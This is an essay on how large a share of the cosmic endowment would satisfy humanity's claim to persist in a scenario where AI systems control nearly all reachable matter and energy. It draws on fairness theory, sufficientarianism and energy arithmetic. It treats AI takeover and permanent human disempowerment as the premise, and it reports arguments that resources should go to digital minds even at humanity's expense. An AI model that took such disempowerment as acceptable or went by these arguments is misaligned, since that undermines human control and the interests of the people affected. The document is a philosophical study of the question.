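# How small a share of cosmic resources would satisfy humanity's claim to persist

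## What is humanity's claim to persist, and who would share the cosmos with it?

Suppose that AI systems come to control almost all the matter and energy that anyone starting from Earth could ever reach. Humans still exist, perhaps in health and comfort, but they hold only what the AIs leave them. Suppose also that the AIs have interests of their own that matter morally. Someone then has to decide how much humans may keep. Earth might be enough, or the solar system, a galaxy, or a fixed percentage of everything within reach.

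The humans in this case can be said to have a claim to persist, meaning that humanity may go on existing even if other beings could make better use of what it needs. "Claim" has a fairly strict sense here. *How to be absolutely fair Part I* (Wintein and Heilmann, 2024) sets out to extend the theory of fairness of the philosopher John Broome, who took claims to be duties owed to the person herself. Such a duty differs from a reason to think the world would go better if she got the thing. A lender has a claim to repayment even when the borrower would spend the money more wisely.

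The online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* presents something close to this scenario as a likely result of the current course of AI development. It argues that fully developed superintelligent AIs would have no use for people, and so no motive to exploit them as farmers exploit animals. Keeping humanity alive would take almost none of their resources, so they would need to retain only a slight regard for human welfare, comparable to what people might feel for an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses. A commenter replied that leaving Earth its sunlight might be as small a sacrifice for such AIs as a couple of dollars is for a billionaire, yet billionaires do not send everyone a couple of dollars. Both arguments concern what AIs would do, and the small sacrifice involved does not settle what they would owe humanity.

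### Digital minds and super-beneficiaries

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers and may have interests that count morally. Nobody can yet say with confidence which systems would qualify. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) therefore defines the category by traits that observers can check, since it is easier to tell whether a system appears to have moral standing than whether it does. The paper also describes digital minds as still largely hypothetical, but the scenario assumes that they exist and have moral standing. Without that assumption, humanity would have no one to share cosmic resources with and no reason to settle for less than everything it could get.

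Dividing cosmic resources between humans and digital minds is awkward because a digital mind might get far more out of a given amount of energy than a person can. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. The idea goes back to Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gains more from any sacrifice than the victims lose. Shulman and Bostrom dropped the older name because it could offend the beings in question.

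People live only so long, have only so many children, and tire of their pleasures. Digital minds would have fewer such limits. In Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, if the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. A mind on fast hardware might experience thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, although it would have to pay for the hardware. And if well-being consists in getting what one wants, engineers could build minds whose desires take very few resources to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist.

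*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, uses "super-beneficiary" a little differently, for a being whose capacity for welfare vastly exceeds a human's. Efficiency matters more than capacity for dividing resources, because a mind capable of enormous happiness might need so many resources that humans would still get more welfare from the same amount. Many of the survey's participants doubted that super-beneficiaries would appear within ten years of the first digital mind, because building them would take breakthroughs and bring little profit. These doubts are reasonable for a single decade but have much less force against a division meant to last as long as the stars, and Shulman and Bostrom claim only that super-beneficiaries would become feasible once technology matures.

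If such beings exist, a simple utilitarian view implies that we ought to hand all resources to these super-beneficiaries and, as Shulman and Bostrom put it, "let humanity perish" once we are no longer useful. They do not endorse this, and most ethical theories reject it. But humans could still be left with too little under a non-utilitarian rule, such as an equal basic income for every citizen, human or digital. If digital citizens can multiply at will, the equal payment shrinks until it no longer keeps a human alive. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) raises the related possibility that beings with a higher moral status than ours could acquire a legitimate dominant claim on scarce resources because of that status rather than their efficiency, even at humanity's expense.

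### The cosmic endowment

This matters mainly because there is a limit, though a distant one, to what humans and AIs could have. The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. Because the universe's expansion is speeding up, remote galaxies keep moving permanently out of reach, even for something travelling at the speed of light. Nick Bostrom imagined a mature civilisation sending out self-copying probes in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage since reposted as *How big is the cosmic endowment*. He concluded that even very fast probes would reach only a finite number of stars. That number is still vast, about 4 × 10^20 according to *Cosmic endowment*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital.

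Cosmic resources are finite, so whatever one party uses is unavailable to others. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats this as the one real loss for humans. Superintelligent AIs could give them excellent medicine and a secure home within whatever resources they had, but could not make more matter. A small reserve (the resources set aside for humanity, in whatever form) would limit how far the minds living on it could grow and, in the very distant future when energy is running down everywhere, how long they could last.

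### Who holds the claim

Whether humanity ought to survive at all is open to dispute. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen asks how far our continued existence is morally desirable, and notes that our treatment of animals may be a bad sign for any digital minds we come to live alongside. Derek Shiller goes further, concluding, as Finneron-Burns reports in *‘Humanity’*, that "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" so that resources could go to artificial minds with better lives. Asking how large a share would satisfy humanity's claim to persist assumes that the claim exists. Even then, "humanity" could refer to at least three different holders of that claim.

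"Humanity" could mean the roughly eight billion people now alive. Their interests are distinct from those of the species or its successors. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) make this distinction in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* when discussing the pace of progress. They note that Earth-originating life may eventually reach its full potential, but people living today gain only if the benefits arrive soon enough for them. A claim that belongs only to these people ends when the last of them dies.

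"Humanity" could also mean a continuing people. Humanity in this sense would survive the death of everyone now alive as long as others came after them, which Finneron-Burns compares to a forest outliving its trees as new ones grow. It could also end while some humans were still alive. In a case she calls Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and reproduce but cannot rebuild the population. Humanity appears to be over in this case, even though the species has survived. She therefore defines humanity as requiring human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing.

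The remaining candidate is a civilisation descended from ours that may no longer be biologically human. Bostrom has defined humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, and the philosopher Toby Ord would count new kinds of moral agents that people create. Finneron-Burns disagrees with both. She would call it extinction if machines replaced us, even if they went on composing music and doing science. She draws on Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the universe and what matters to us. She suggests it may matter to us that humans are the ones doing these things.

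Bostrom's definition has a more immediate problem when used to divide the cosmos, because AIs built on Earth are also Earth-originating intelligent life. Read literally, the definition already gives humanity everything in the scenario and leaves nothing to divide. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* avoids this by adding a condition. It counts any minds that develop out of present civilisation as "the future of humanity", even if none of them are biological humans, but excludes sufficiently alien AIs unless those within that future would, on reflection, endorse them as a good part of it. Treating a descendant civilisation as a claimant alongside the AIs requires roughly this kind of condition.

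### Why the reason for the claim affects its size

The most modest ground for the claim is the right not to be killed. This right forbids AIs from taking away the air, food or sunlight that living people depend on, because that would kill them. Respecting it requires enough resources to keep today's population alive until each person dies in the ordinary course of things. The right does not by itself entitle anyone to descendants. If people chose to stop having children, AIs could take over all of Earth in a little over a century without killing anyone.

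"The ordinary course of things" could come to include much longer lives. Bostrom and colleagues think that technology might free human lifespans from ageing and local accidents, plausibly not long after superintelligence arrives. A claim to one's lifetime might then last as long as there is energy to live on. The number of claimants would never rise, but their total resource use could become very large. How far the claim extends depends largely on whether withholding a treatment for ageing counts as killing or only as declining to help.

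Another ground for the claim is the value of humanity's continued existence. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) contrasts two reasons for sustaining the species. One is to maximise the number of happy lives, but this would do little to support humanity's claim, because digital minds could supply happy lives with fewer resources. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that sustaining it is the fitting response. Fanciullo explains this idea by comparing humanity to natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. As Frick also points out, someone who cherishes such a thing wants it to last but need not want more of it. This suggests that a fairly small population, sustained indefinitely, might be enough.

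It is hard to say how small a share would be enough, because nobody has a precise figure for the number of people needed to preserve humanity. Finneron-Burns points out that humanity, unlike a monument, consists of people who die, so preserving it means creating new people. Frick also wants humanity to survive in a flourishing state, so two people barely subsisting would not be enough, and the population would have to be large enough to sustain a culture. But nothing in the argument gives a reason to fill galaxies.

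This ground also may not support a claim at all, in Broome's sense. Someone who lets a great cathedral fall into ruin may act wrongly without wronging the cathedral. If humanity matters in the way cathedrals do, AIs that let it die out might be blameworthy without having failed in a duty to anyone. Treating humanity as a continuing people with interests of its own would mean the duty could be owed to humanity itself, but one could reject that further step.

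The third possible ground is a right to part of a common stock. No human or AI made the stars. If they belong to everyone in common, humans can ask for a portion whether or not they need it. A similar argument might apply to the AIs' wealth, so far as it grew out of knowledge that humans built up together. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) makes a related argument about the present day, that everyone is entitled to benefit from advanced technology, including advanced AI. It bases this entitlement on human rights, beneficence, contingencies of birth, what it calls the global tree of knowledge, and global economic justice. But the paper is about people's entitlement to what inventors and organisations produce, and extending it to a division with AIs takes further argument. Not all of its grounds support a claim to a share, either. Beneficence, for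 instance, might be satisfied once everybody was living well.

If humanity's share of cosmic resources is fixed at, say, one percent, the amount it gets depends on the total available. If alien civilisations turn out to hold half of the galaxies within reach, humanity gets half as much as it otherwise would. If better engineering doubles the usable energy from each star, humanity gets twice as much energy. The resources needed to keep eight billion people alive are the same in either case.

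### Enough and a fair share

An everyday case from Wintein and Heilmann helps show the difference between a fair share and having enough. Anna and Beta work on a joint project, Anna for one day a week and Beta for three. When they part ways, the project is worth 20, so Anna's fair share is 5. If Anna's rent were also 5, a detail not in the original, her share would happen to be exactly enough to cover it.

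Her fair share depends on the value of the project, but the rent she needs to pay does not. If the project is worth 2,000, her fair share is 500 and her rent is still 5, so a partner who gives her 5 has given her enough but cheated her. If the project is worth only 4, her fair share is 1, and she cannot pay the rent even though nobody has treated her unfairly. Similarly, if there were enough digital minds, each with an equal claim, humanity's fair share could be less than it needs to survive, although people tend to assume that a fair share is more generous than a share that is just enough.

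In Wintein and Heilmann's terms, an absolute claim is one whose amount doesn't depend on what anybody else has or deserves, such as a debt. A notional claim is a claim to some part of a thing, and the size of that part depends on how the claim compares with other people's. A claim to enough is like a debt, because anything beyond full payment is a gift. If enough is all that humanity can demand, AIs that hand over a spare galaxy are being kind, but if humanity has a right to a fair share, they may still owe more. Wintein and Heilmann also allow groups to hold claims. In their example, Anna and Beta together have an absolute claim to the whole 20 against the trustee who is dividing it, although neither has one alone. Humanity as a whole could likewise hold a claim that no individual human holds.

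The smallest candidate reserve is Earth with its sunlight, followed by the solar system and then a galaxy, presumably our own. The largest is a fixed fraction of all cosmic resources. Shulman and Bostrom use 0.01 percent in their example, which would still be about 400,000 galaxies if, as *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* states, about 4 billion are within reach.

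## How large are the candidate shares, and how long would each last?

Energy is the most useful common measure for reserves as different as a planet and a ten-thousandth of the reachable universe. People also need metals, water and room, but with enough energy they can recycle or build all of these. They cannot recycle the energy itself, because it turns into waste heat as they use it.

Humanity's current energy use is a natural unit for measuring these shares. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules. That averages about 2 × 10^13 watts, or roughly 2,500 watts per person.

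The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, the figure used in *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). At Earth's distance of 150 million kilometres, that light has spread over a sphere, and Earth blocks only a small disc of it. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) divides the area of the disc by the area of the sphere and gets 4.53 × 10^-10, so Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts. AIs that left Earth its sunlight and took the rest would give up one part in 2.2 billion of a single star's output.

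*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) gives a total of 4 × 10^37 watts for the Milky Way. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that 10^18 to 10^20 stars are within reach, and the table treats each as if it were as bright as the Sun.

| Share | Stars | Power (watts) | Multiple of present use | Years until 1% annual growth uses it all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight | a sliver of one | 1.7 × 10^17 | 8,600 | 900 |
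| The Sun's whole output | 1 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^13 | 3,100 |
| The Milky Way | 2.5 × 10^11 | 4 × 10^37 | 2 × 10^24 | 5,600 |
| 0.01% of the endowment | 10^14 to 10^16 | 3.8 × 10^40 to 3.8 × 10^42 | 1.9 × 10^27 to 1.9 × 10^29 | 6,300 to 6,800 |
| All of the endowment | 10^18 to 10^20 | 3.8 × 10^44 to 3.8 × 10^46 | 1.9 × 10^31 to 1.9 × 10^33 | 7,200 to 7,700 |

The last column ignores travel time, which turns out to matter a great deal for the bottom three rows.

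A 0.01 percent share of the endowment comes to between 10^14 and 10^16 stars, or 12,500 to 1.25 million for each of the eight billion people now alive if divided equally. Even at the low end, one person would have more than 10^17 times the power that all of humanity uses today. Going from Earth's sunlight to this share would multiply humanity's power by at least 10^23, and owning the whole endowment would multiply it by only another 10,000.

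### Why the estimates differ

Published figures for the endowment vary by several orders of magnitude, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about travel and what to count.

The expansion of the universe sets the outer limit, which now lies 16.5 billion light-years away. Ord calls the region inside this limit the affectable universe, and calculates that it holds less than 5 percent of the galaxies we can see. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), deep telescope pictures like the Hubble Deep Field mostly show galaxies already beyond this limit. About three more galaxies cross it every year, or one part in five billion of the total, so a division of the endowment would hardly need revising even if agreeing on it took a million years.

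Ord puts about 20 billion galaxies inside the limit. Armstrong and Sandberg get 4.13 billion for probes launched at 99 percent of the speed of light. Part of the gap comes from distance, since their probes reach about 13.3 billion light-years and Ord's limit encloses nearly twice the volume they can reach. The rest comes mainly from what counts as a galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg started from a count of "bright" galaxies, while Ord used a more recent survey estimate with more than twice as many galaxies per unit of volume. Many of the extra galaxies are small and faint, so the difference in resources is smaller than the difference in galaxy counts suggests.

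Speed makes an even bigger difference. Armstrong and Sandberg find that probes launched at 80 percent of light speed reach 762 million galaxies, and at 50 percent only 116 million. Ord uses a simpler rule: reachable volume grows with the cube of speed, so travelling at a tenth of light speed brings a thousandth of the matter within reach. By that rule, halving the speed should reduce the reachable volume by a factor of eight, but Armstrong and Sandberg's figures fall by a factor of 36 between 99 and 50 percent. The two calculations are consistent because they describe different journeys. Ord's ships repeatedly stop and accelerate back to full speed. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast, and the expansion of space gradually slows them relative to the galaxies they pass. Ord notes that coasting can cut the distance reached by as much as half.

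The total also depends on the number of stars in each galaxy. The Milky Way has about 250 billion, and 4 billion galaxies of that size would hold 10^21 stars, ten times the top of the range that Bostrom and colleagues give. But the Milky Way is unusually large, and Ord's power figures imply that the average reachable galaxy is only about a twentieth as bright. Ord's star count is higher still, at 10^21 to 10^23, but most stars are much dimmer than the Sun. Ord's estimate of all reachable starlight is 4 × 10^46 watts, almost exactly what 10^20 Suns would produce. The estimates therefore differ much less in energy than in the number of stars.

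All of them assume that no other civilisation gets there first and that the standard account of cosmic expansion is right. If dark energy, the unknown cause of the expansion's acceleration, behaves differently than most cosmologists think, the number of reachable galaxies might have no limit. Ord points out that even then a civilisation would probably have a finite territory, because it would eventually run into neighbours on every side.

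### If humanity stayed the same size

If humanity never used more power than it does now, Earth and its sunlight would be plenty. Without intervention, the planet should stay habitable for about another billion years before the slowly brightening Sun makes it too hot. Over that time, a constant population of eight billion people, each living for a century, would add up to 8 × 10^16 lives.

Humanity would not run short of fuel. The oceans contain deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn, and Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that it holds 15.8 × 10^12 exajoules of energy. At humanity's present rate of energy use, this would last 25 billion years, much longer than the Sun will.

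People who wanted to continue after Earth became uninhabitable would need somewhere else to live and a claim to some of the solar system's matter. The Sun's mass is about 2 × 10^30 kilograms, roughly 70 percent of it hydrogen. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that fusing deuterium with tritium, the reaction most reactor designs use, turns 0.375 percent of the fuel's mass into energy. Fusing ordinary hydrogen into helium yields about 0.7 percent. At these efficiencies, the Sun's hydrogen would yield between 5 × 10^44 and 9 × 10^44 joules. At the present demand of 2 × 10^13 watts, that energy would last about 10^24 years, some seventy trillion times the current age of the universe.

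The Sun will stop shining long before 10^24 years have passed, because it gives off 19 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses, nearly all of it into empty space. Getting the full 10^24 years would mean taking the star apart and storing its hydrogen, which is well beyond any existing technology. A right to the Sun's light would last for billions of years, while a right to its matter could last vastly longer, but only if the holders stopped it from burning in the ordinary way. A right to the sunlight that reaches Earth would be worth something only as long as whoever controls the Sun lets it go on shining.

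Ord notes that matter spiralling into a black hole can release 5.7 percent of its mass as light, which is more efficient than fusion. If future engineers could exploit this, one Sun's worth of matter would last more than ten times as long.

For a population that stays at its present size and level of consumption, one star is close to inexhaustible. A galaxy would still provide some insurance, since people spread over many independent star systems could survive the loss of any one. The benefit of further galaxies does not grow in proportion to their number, because in about 150 billion years cosmic expansion will have cut off our Local Group, a cluster of 55 galaxies bound together by gravity, from everything outside it. If humanity's share were scattered across the reachable universe, humans would by then have split into separate peoples who could never contact one another again.

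Digital descendants could get more from the same share by waiting, because the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information falls with temperature and the universe is cooling. By Ord's figures, a civilisation that saved its fuel for 500 billion years could perform at most a trillion times as much computation with it as it could today. Hardware that works reliably at such low temperatures may be impossible, however, and the gain would not help descendants who still have biological bodies to feed.

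### If humanity kept growing

Energy use grew by an average of 2.14 percent a year between 1964 and 2024, according to Nachtrieb and Smith, and by 1.7 percent in 2025, according to the Energy Institute. A lower rate of 1 percent a year would still double consumption about every 70 years.

If use starts at today's level and grows by 1 percent a year, it reaches the limit of a given share after

t = ln(share / present use) / ln(1.01)

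years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Earth's sunlight is 8,600 times present use. The logarithm of 8,600 is about 9.06, the logarithm of 1.01 is about 0.00995, and dividing one by the other gives roughly 900 years. The same sum for the Sun's whole output gives 3,100 years. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev got a similar answer, 3,200 years, in 1964, when humanity was using less energy.

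People living on Earth could not use anything close to the Sun's whole output, because the waste heat would kill them. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that energy use growing at about 1 percent a year makes an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years, whether the energy comes from starlight or from fuel. A reserve of Earth alone therefore allows about a thousand years of growth at this rate, however much energy the AIs are willing to send.

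Larger shares also add much less time than their size suggests, because how long a share lasts depends on the logarithm of its size. Multiplying a share by ten adds only about 230 years of growth, whatever its original size. If the endowment contains 10^20 stars, 0.01 percent of it would last for 6,800 years, and the other 99.99 percent would add only about 930 more. The hundredfold uncertainty over the number of reachable stars corresponds to a difference of about 460 years.

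The same arithmetic applies to better technology. If people learned to do everything they do now with a millionth of the energy, their share would last about 1,400 years longer, just as if it were a million times larger. The calculation covers any kind of growth that needs proportionally more energy, but not the ways people could become happier or wiser without using more power.

The growth rate matters far more than the size of the share. Nachtrieb and Smith point out that the time to exhaustion is inversely proportional to the rate. At 0.5 percent a year, the same 0.01 percent share would last about 13,500 years, so halving the growth rate adds more than seven times as much time as acquiring everything else in the reachable universe. At the historical rate of 2.14 percent, the share would last only 3,200 years. AI's electricity demand has lately been growing by 15 percent a year, and at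 that rate the share would last less than 500 years.

Even enormous stockpiles would run out within several thousand years if consumption grew by 1 percent a year. The deuterium in the oceans would last 25 billion years at a constant rate of consumption, but about 1,900 years with that growth. The Sun's hydrogen would last 10^24 years at a constant rate, but about 5,100 years with growth, assuming it could be burned that fast.

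### The speed of light

The calculation so far leaves out the time people would need to reach their share. The nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so nobody could be using its stars 6,800 years from now.

If settlers set out from Earth today in every direction at the speed of light, after t years they would have reached everything within t light-years, a sphere whose volume is proportional to t^3. That volume grows by a fraction of about 3/t each year, which is 3 percent after 100 years, 1 percent after 300 years, and 0.1 percent after 3,000 years. Demand that grows at a constant 1 percent a year would therefore grow faster than the accessible volume after the first 300 years.

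The first few stars the settlers reached would supply far more power than anyone needed. But if stars along the way are about as densely packed as they are near the Sun, then by a rough calculation, demand growing at 1 percent a year would exceed all the starlight within reach after a little over 5,000 years. By then the settlers would have covered only a small part of the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light-years across. Growth at this rate would therefore have to stop at the same time whether humanity owned one galaxy, 0.01 percent of the endowment or all of it, and the extra 930 years that the whole endowment seemed to offer could never be used.

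Colin McInnes called this limit the "light cage". *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) explains that McInnes imagined settlers filling space at a constant density, beginning with a sphere the size of Earth and growing by 1 percent a year. They hit the limit after 8,000 years, when the sphere is 300 light-years in radius and its edge has to move at the speed of light to keep up with the growth. This is longer than 5,000 years because McInnes tracks the volume people occupy, not the energy they use. Slower ships make the cage much smaller but barely change when settlers reach it. At 1 percent of light speed, its radius would be 3 light-years, less than the distance to the nearest star.

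*Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) applies the same reasoning to population growth of 0.87 to 1.23 percent a year and gets a limit of roughly 230 to 330 light-years. It calls the date when growth hits the limit "doomsday", but explains that this more likely means a fairly sudden change in how people live than the end of the species. Settlers could keep reaching new stars after that date, but their numbers and energy use would have to grow by a smaller percentage each year.

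The light-speed limit holds even if the endowment is infinite, because the contents of an infinite universe would arrive no sooner. No finite share can support a constant rate of growth forever, however low the rate. To make 0.01 percent of 10^20 stars last for a billion years, humanity would have to keep its average growth in power use below about seven millionths of one percent a year. Whether people are entitled to grow in number or ability is a moral question that cannot be settled by physics.

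## How much is enough?

No share can meet demands that grow forever, so the size of humanity's claim depends largely on whether people are entitled to everything they could use or only to enough. Sufficientarianism is the view that justice requires that everyone have enough, and that inequality above that level matters little or not at all. If this view is right, humanity's claim is only as large as its needs, and AIs could keep the rest of the cosmos without treating anyone unjustly.

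The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the view its modern form in "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987). He argued that equality has no moral importance in itself, and that dividing things equally can be disastrous. If ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive and only forty units exist, all ten will die if each gets four units. Giving five units each to eight people could save those eight.

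Frankfurt, quoted in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (Shields 2012), says that people have enough money when they are content with having no more, or when it would be reasonable for them to be content. They might still have a use for more money and welcome a pay rise, but they cannot reasonably blame whatever is wrong with their lives on a lack of money.

### The positive and negative theses

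Paula Casal's "Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough" (2007) separates two claims within the sufficiency view. The positive thesis is that it matters whether people live above a certain threshold, free from deprivation. The negative thesis is that once they do, certain further requirements on who gets what, such as equality, no longer matter. Casal accepts the positive thesis but rejects the negative one. Farrelly (2007), in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, reports her conclusion that principles of sufficiency can supplement principles of equality and priority but cannot replace them.

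Suppose humanity needs the solar system to have enough, and AIs take everything else. Under the positive thesis, humans could complain if the AIs left them less than the solar system. The conclusion that humans have no complaint about how the rest is distributed also requires the negative thesis.

A simple case in Casal's *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future* (2024) helps show how sufficiency differs from its rivals. Suppose you can feed either a starving stranger or one who is slightly hungry. A utilitarian feeds the starving stranger if that does the most good. A prioritarian does so because benefits count for more the worse off the recipient is, an egalitarian because it narrows the gap between the two, and a sufficientarian because the starving stranger is further from having enough. All four agree here, but they would disagree if both strangers had eaten well and one was richer than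 the other.

Roger Crisp used a case much like that in 2003 to defend the negative thesis. In his Beverly Hills case, you can give fine wine either to ten Rich people, whose welfare is 80, or to ten thousand Super-rich people, whose welfare is 90. Crisp thought it absurd to give the Rich priority just because they are worse off. In his view, the special concern we owe to the badly off comes from compassion, and an impartial spectator would stop feeling compassion for people whose lives were already good enough.

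Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism defended*, replied on behalf of equality. Cholewa, in *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*, keeps Crisp's fixed threshold but adds a second threshold that moves with relative fairness. The Beverly Hills example is a poor guide to dividing the cosmos, because wine is a luxury and the Super-rich do not decide how much the Rich will ever own.

### From subsistence to a living culture

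Sufficientarians disagree about where the threshold lies. Davies (2022) explains in *The prospects for ‘prospect utilitarianism’* that Robert Huseby's 2010 defence of sufficientarianism has two thresholds, one at subsistence and one at full contentment.

Subsistence takes very little energy. A person needs about 120 watts of food energy, so feeding eight billion people takes roughly a twentieth of the energy humanity now uses. If crops turned half a percent of the light falling on them into food, they would need about a thousandth of Earth's sunlight. The remaining sunlight keeps the oceans from freezing, so AIs could not simply take it. But they could move everyone into heated shelters and grow food under lamps, and this would still meet the subsistence threshold, though few people would call it enough.

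A decent human life requires more than food and warmth. Casal's examples of deprivation include ignorance and insecurity as well as poverty. Nielsen's *A New Theory of Sufficientarian Justice* (2025) sets out eight spheres of capability, with a threshold in each. The physical resources required are still modest. If everyone used four times the present average amount of energy, roughly what Americans use, humanity would need about one part in two thousand of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Earth would therefore be a large enough reserve for as long as it stayed habitable.

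Full contentment might not take much more. Casal cites evidence that above a certain level people with more resources do not report greater satisfaction, and that satisfaction in North America apparently peaked in the 1950s. Economists dispute how much satisfaction levels off. Even if it does, the surveys cover people with ordinary lifespans, so they are weak evidence of what anyone would do with a thousand extra years.

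Another possible threshold, drawn from the libertarian defence of private property, is the means to pursue one's own projects. John Locke thought that people could come to own unowned things by working on them, at least where they left "enough, and as good" for others. The philosopher Fabian Wendt reads this condition as a guarantee of sufficient resources in *Libertarian property rights and the Lockean sufficiency proviso*, written for the blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

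Wendt argues that the practice of private property is justified because people pursue projects. Almost every project needs external resources, and people have to be able to count on keeping them. But people without sufficient resources cannot live as project pursuers, so anyone who defends property for this reason should want everyone to have enough to do so. Wendt calls this condition the sufficiency proviso.

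The proviso applies to the whole practice of property, not to each acquisition separately. AIs could claim a distant galaxy without first checking whether doing so left enough for humans, but their system of ownership as a whole would have to enable every human to live as a project pursuer. The AIs would not have to leave any stars unclaimed, because Wendt allows people to get their sufficient share through gift or exchange, and a basic income might provide it.

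Most human projects, such as raising a family or running a farm, fit comfortably on Earth. Founding a town around another star would require more, but Wendt's proviso guarantees only that people can spend their lives pursuing projects, not that every project they might choose will succeed. The solar system would leave plenty of room for such lives.

From the libertarian side, *The Tenuous Foundations of the Sufficiency Proviso* finds several weaknesses in Wendt's argument and concludes that it fails to establish any such proviso. Morozov (2024), in *Why the Sufficiency Proviso Is Not Enough*, argues that the appeal to project pursuit supports equal shares, not merely sufficient ones. This objection makes a huge difference at this scale, since it would replace a claim to one planet or star with a claim to an equal part of everything. Wendt can reply that a person either can or cannot live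 as a project pursuer, and that someone who can does not lose that ability when a neighbour gets richer. That seems right as long as the neighbour's wealth does not crowd out the person's own plans.

These thresholds apply to individuals, but humanity may also need certain things to survive as a people, such as a viable population. An old rule of thumb in conservation biology puts the minimum at about 50 breeding adults to avoid serious inbreeding and 500 to keep enough genetic variety in the long run. Living cultures require many more people. There are about 7,000 languages today, and if each needed 10,000 speakers to flourish, 70 million people, less than one percent of the present population, would be enough to sustain them all.

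A people could survive on less energy than the individuals now alive need, but it may need particular places. A herding culture cannot carry on without pasture, and an orbital reserve with ample energy would not replace it. A people's needs also have no obvious end date, so it would eventually need somewhere other than Earth to live.

Casal describes the sufficientarian goal as "adequate protection" against deprivation, since nobody can guarantee that people will escape it. Such protection could well include a second home for humanity around another star, but is very unlikely to include the whole Milky Way.

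### Does it matter that the line is arbitrary?

Critics object that any threshold is arbitrary. If 2,500 watts per person is enough, leaving someone with 2,499 is hardly a grave injustice. Yet on a strict version of the view, providing the missing watt would take priority over any benefit, however large, to people above the threshold.

Part of Casal's answer is that whether a threshold looks arbitrary depends on what we measure. Welfare and resources come in continuous amounts with no natural stopping point, so a line drawn through them looks arbitrary, but needs can have a natural threshold. She cites the philosopher David Wiggins, who understands needs as conditions that must hold for a person to avoid harm. For example, a person has enough vitamin C when they no longer risk scurvy, a level nobody chose. This answer works best near subsistence, because how much education or leisure a decent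 life requires depends partly on how people want to live.

Timmer (2021) replies more directly that a threshold can belong to the best theory of justice without resting on a fact of nature. Institutions do draw such lines, as American courts did when they decided that some Native nations were owed a "moderate living" from fishing. But the objection was to treating a threshold as a basic principle of justice, and a rule that courts can apply need not be one.

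Much of the imprecision hardly matters on a cosmic scale, though. AIs that were unsure how much energy a decent life takes could give each of the eight billion people now alive a million times the present average energy use, using only one part in 19 million of the Sun's output. It would be harder to decide what kinds of things count as needs. If people need an endless life rather than just a decent one, for example, the resources required grow from a planet to everything within reach.

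### When AIs keep everything above the line

Suppose every human is just above the threshold, AIs hold 10^20 stars, and another galaxy becomes available. Giving it to humans would transform their prospects, while the AIs would barely notice the difference. If the negative thesis is true, there is no reason of justice to prefer humans, so the AIs could take the galaxy themselves or toss a coin for it.

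Casal thinks objections of this kind are decisive against combining the two theses within a single generation. She also notes that people justify caring less about equality between distant generations by saying that these generations do not share a political community and that inequality between them is less likely to lead to exploitation or domination. She compares caring about such inequality to worrying about whether individuals in another galaxy are better off than us.

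In this scenario, the better-off individuals may be in another galaxy. But they would be AIs that had decided how much of the universe humans could have, and people on Earth would not be indifferent to them. Distance may weaken the case for equality between strangers, but it does much less to excuse a party that divided the resources and took the larger share.

Some sufficientarians, including Axelsen and Nielsen in *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress*, defend the negative thesis by arguing that the troubling inequalities are really shortages. If AIs' wealth left humans insecure, humans would lack enough security, and the arrangement would already be wrong under the positive thesis. Nielsen's more recent chapter, *Multiple Threshold Sufficientarianism*, calls for complete indifference to inequality only when nobody is below any relevant threshold.

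This defence makes the negative thesis easier to accept but the threshold more demanding. If having enough includes equal standing with the AIs, for example, humans may be unable to have enough while the AIs own nearly everything. The defence also does not resolve the case of the extra galaxy, because humans could be secure and respected and still gain far more from it than the AIs would.

Liam Shields gives up the negative thesis instead. In *Reply to Critics*, Shields (2017) restates the position of his 2016 book *Just Enough*, which keeps the positive thesis and adds what he calls the shift thesis. According to the shift thesis, our reasons to benefit people weaken at a different rate once they have enough. Those reasons need not disappear, so AIs could still owe humans part of the extra galaxy.

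A shift can happen because some reasons are satiable, meaning they can be fully met. Shields's example is our reason to secure the social conditions in which people can hold their beliefs freely. Once humans have these conditions, gaining another galaxy doesn't satisfy that reason any further, though it might satisfy other reasons.

Shields also suggests that a shift could explain when people may favour their own group. Everyone might have an impartial duty to help others reach the threshold, but be free to put their compatriots first once everyone has reached it. AIs would then have to secure enough for humans before favouring other AIs with the rest. This would give the AIs a reason to keep most of the stars even if inequality matters. But it assumes that the AIs are entitled to distribute the stars, which humans might dispute.

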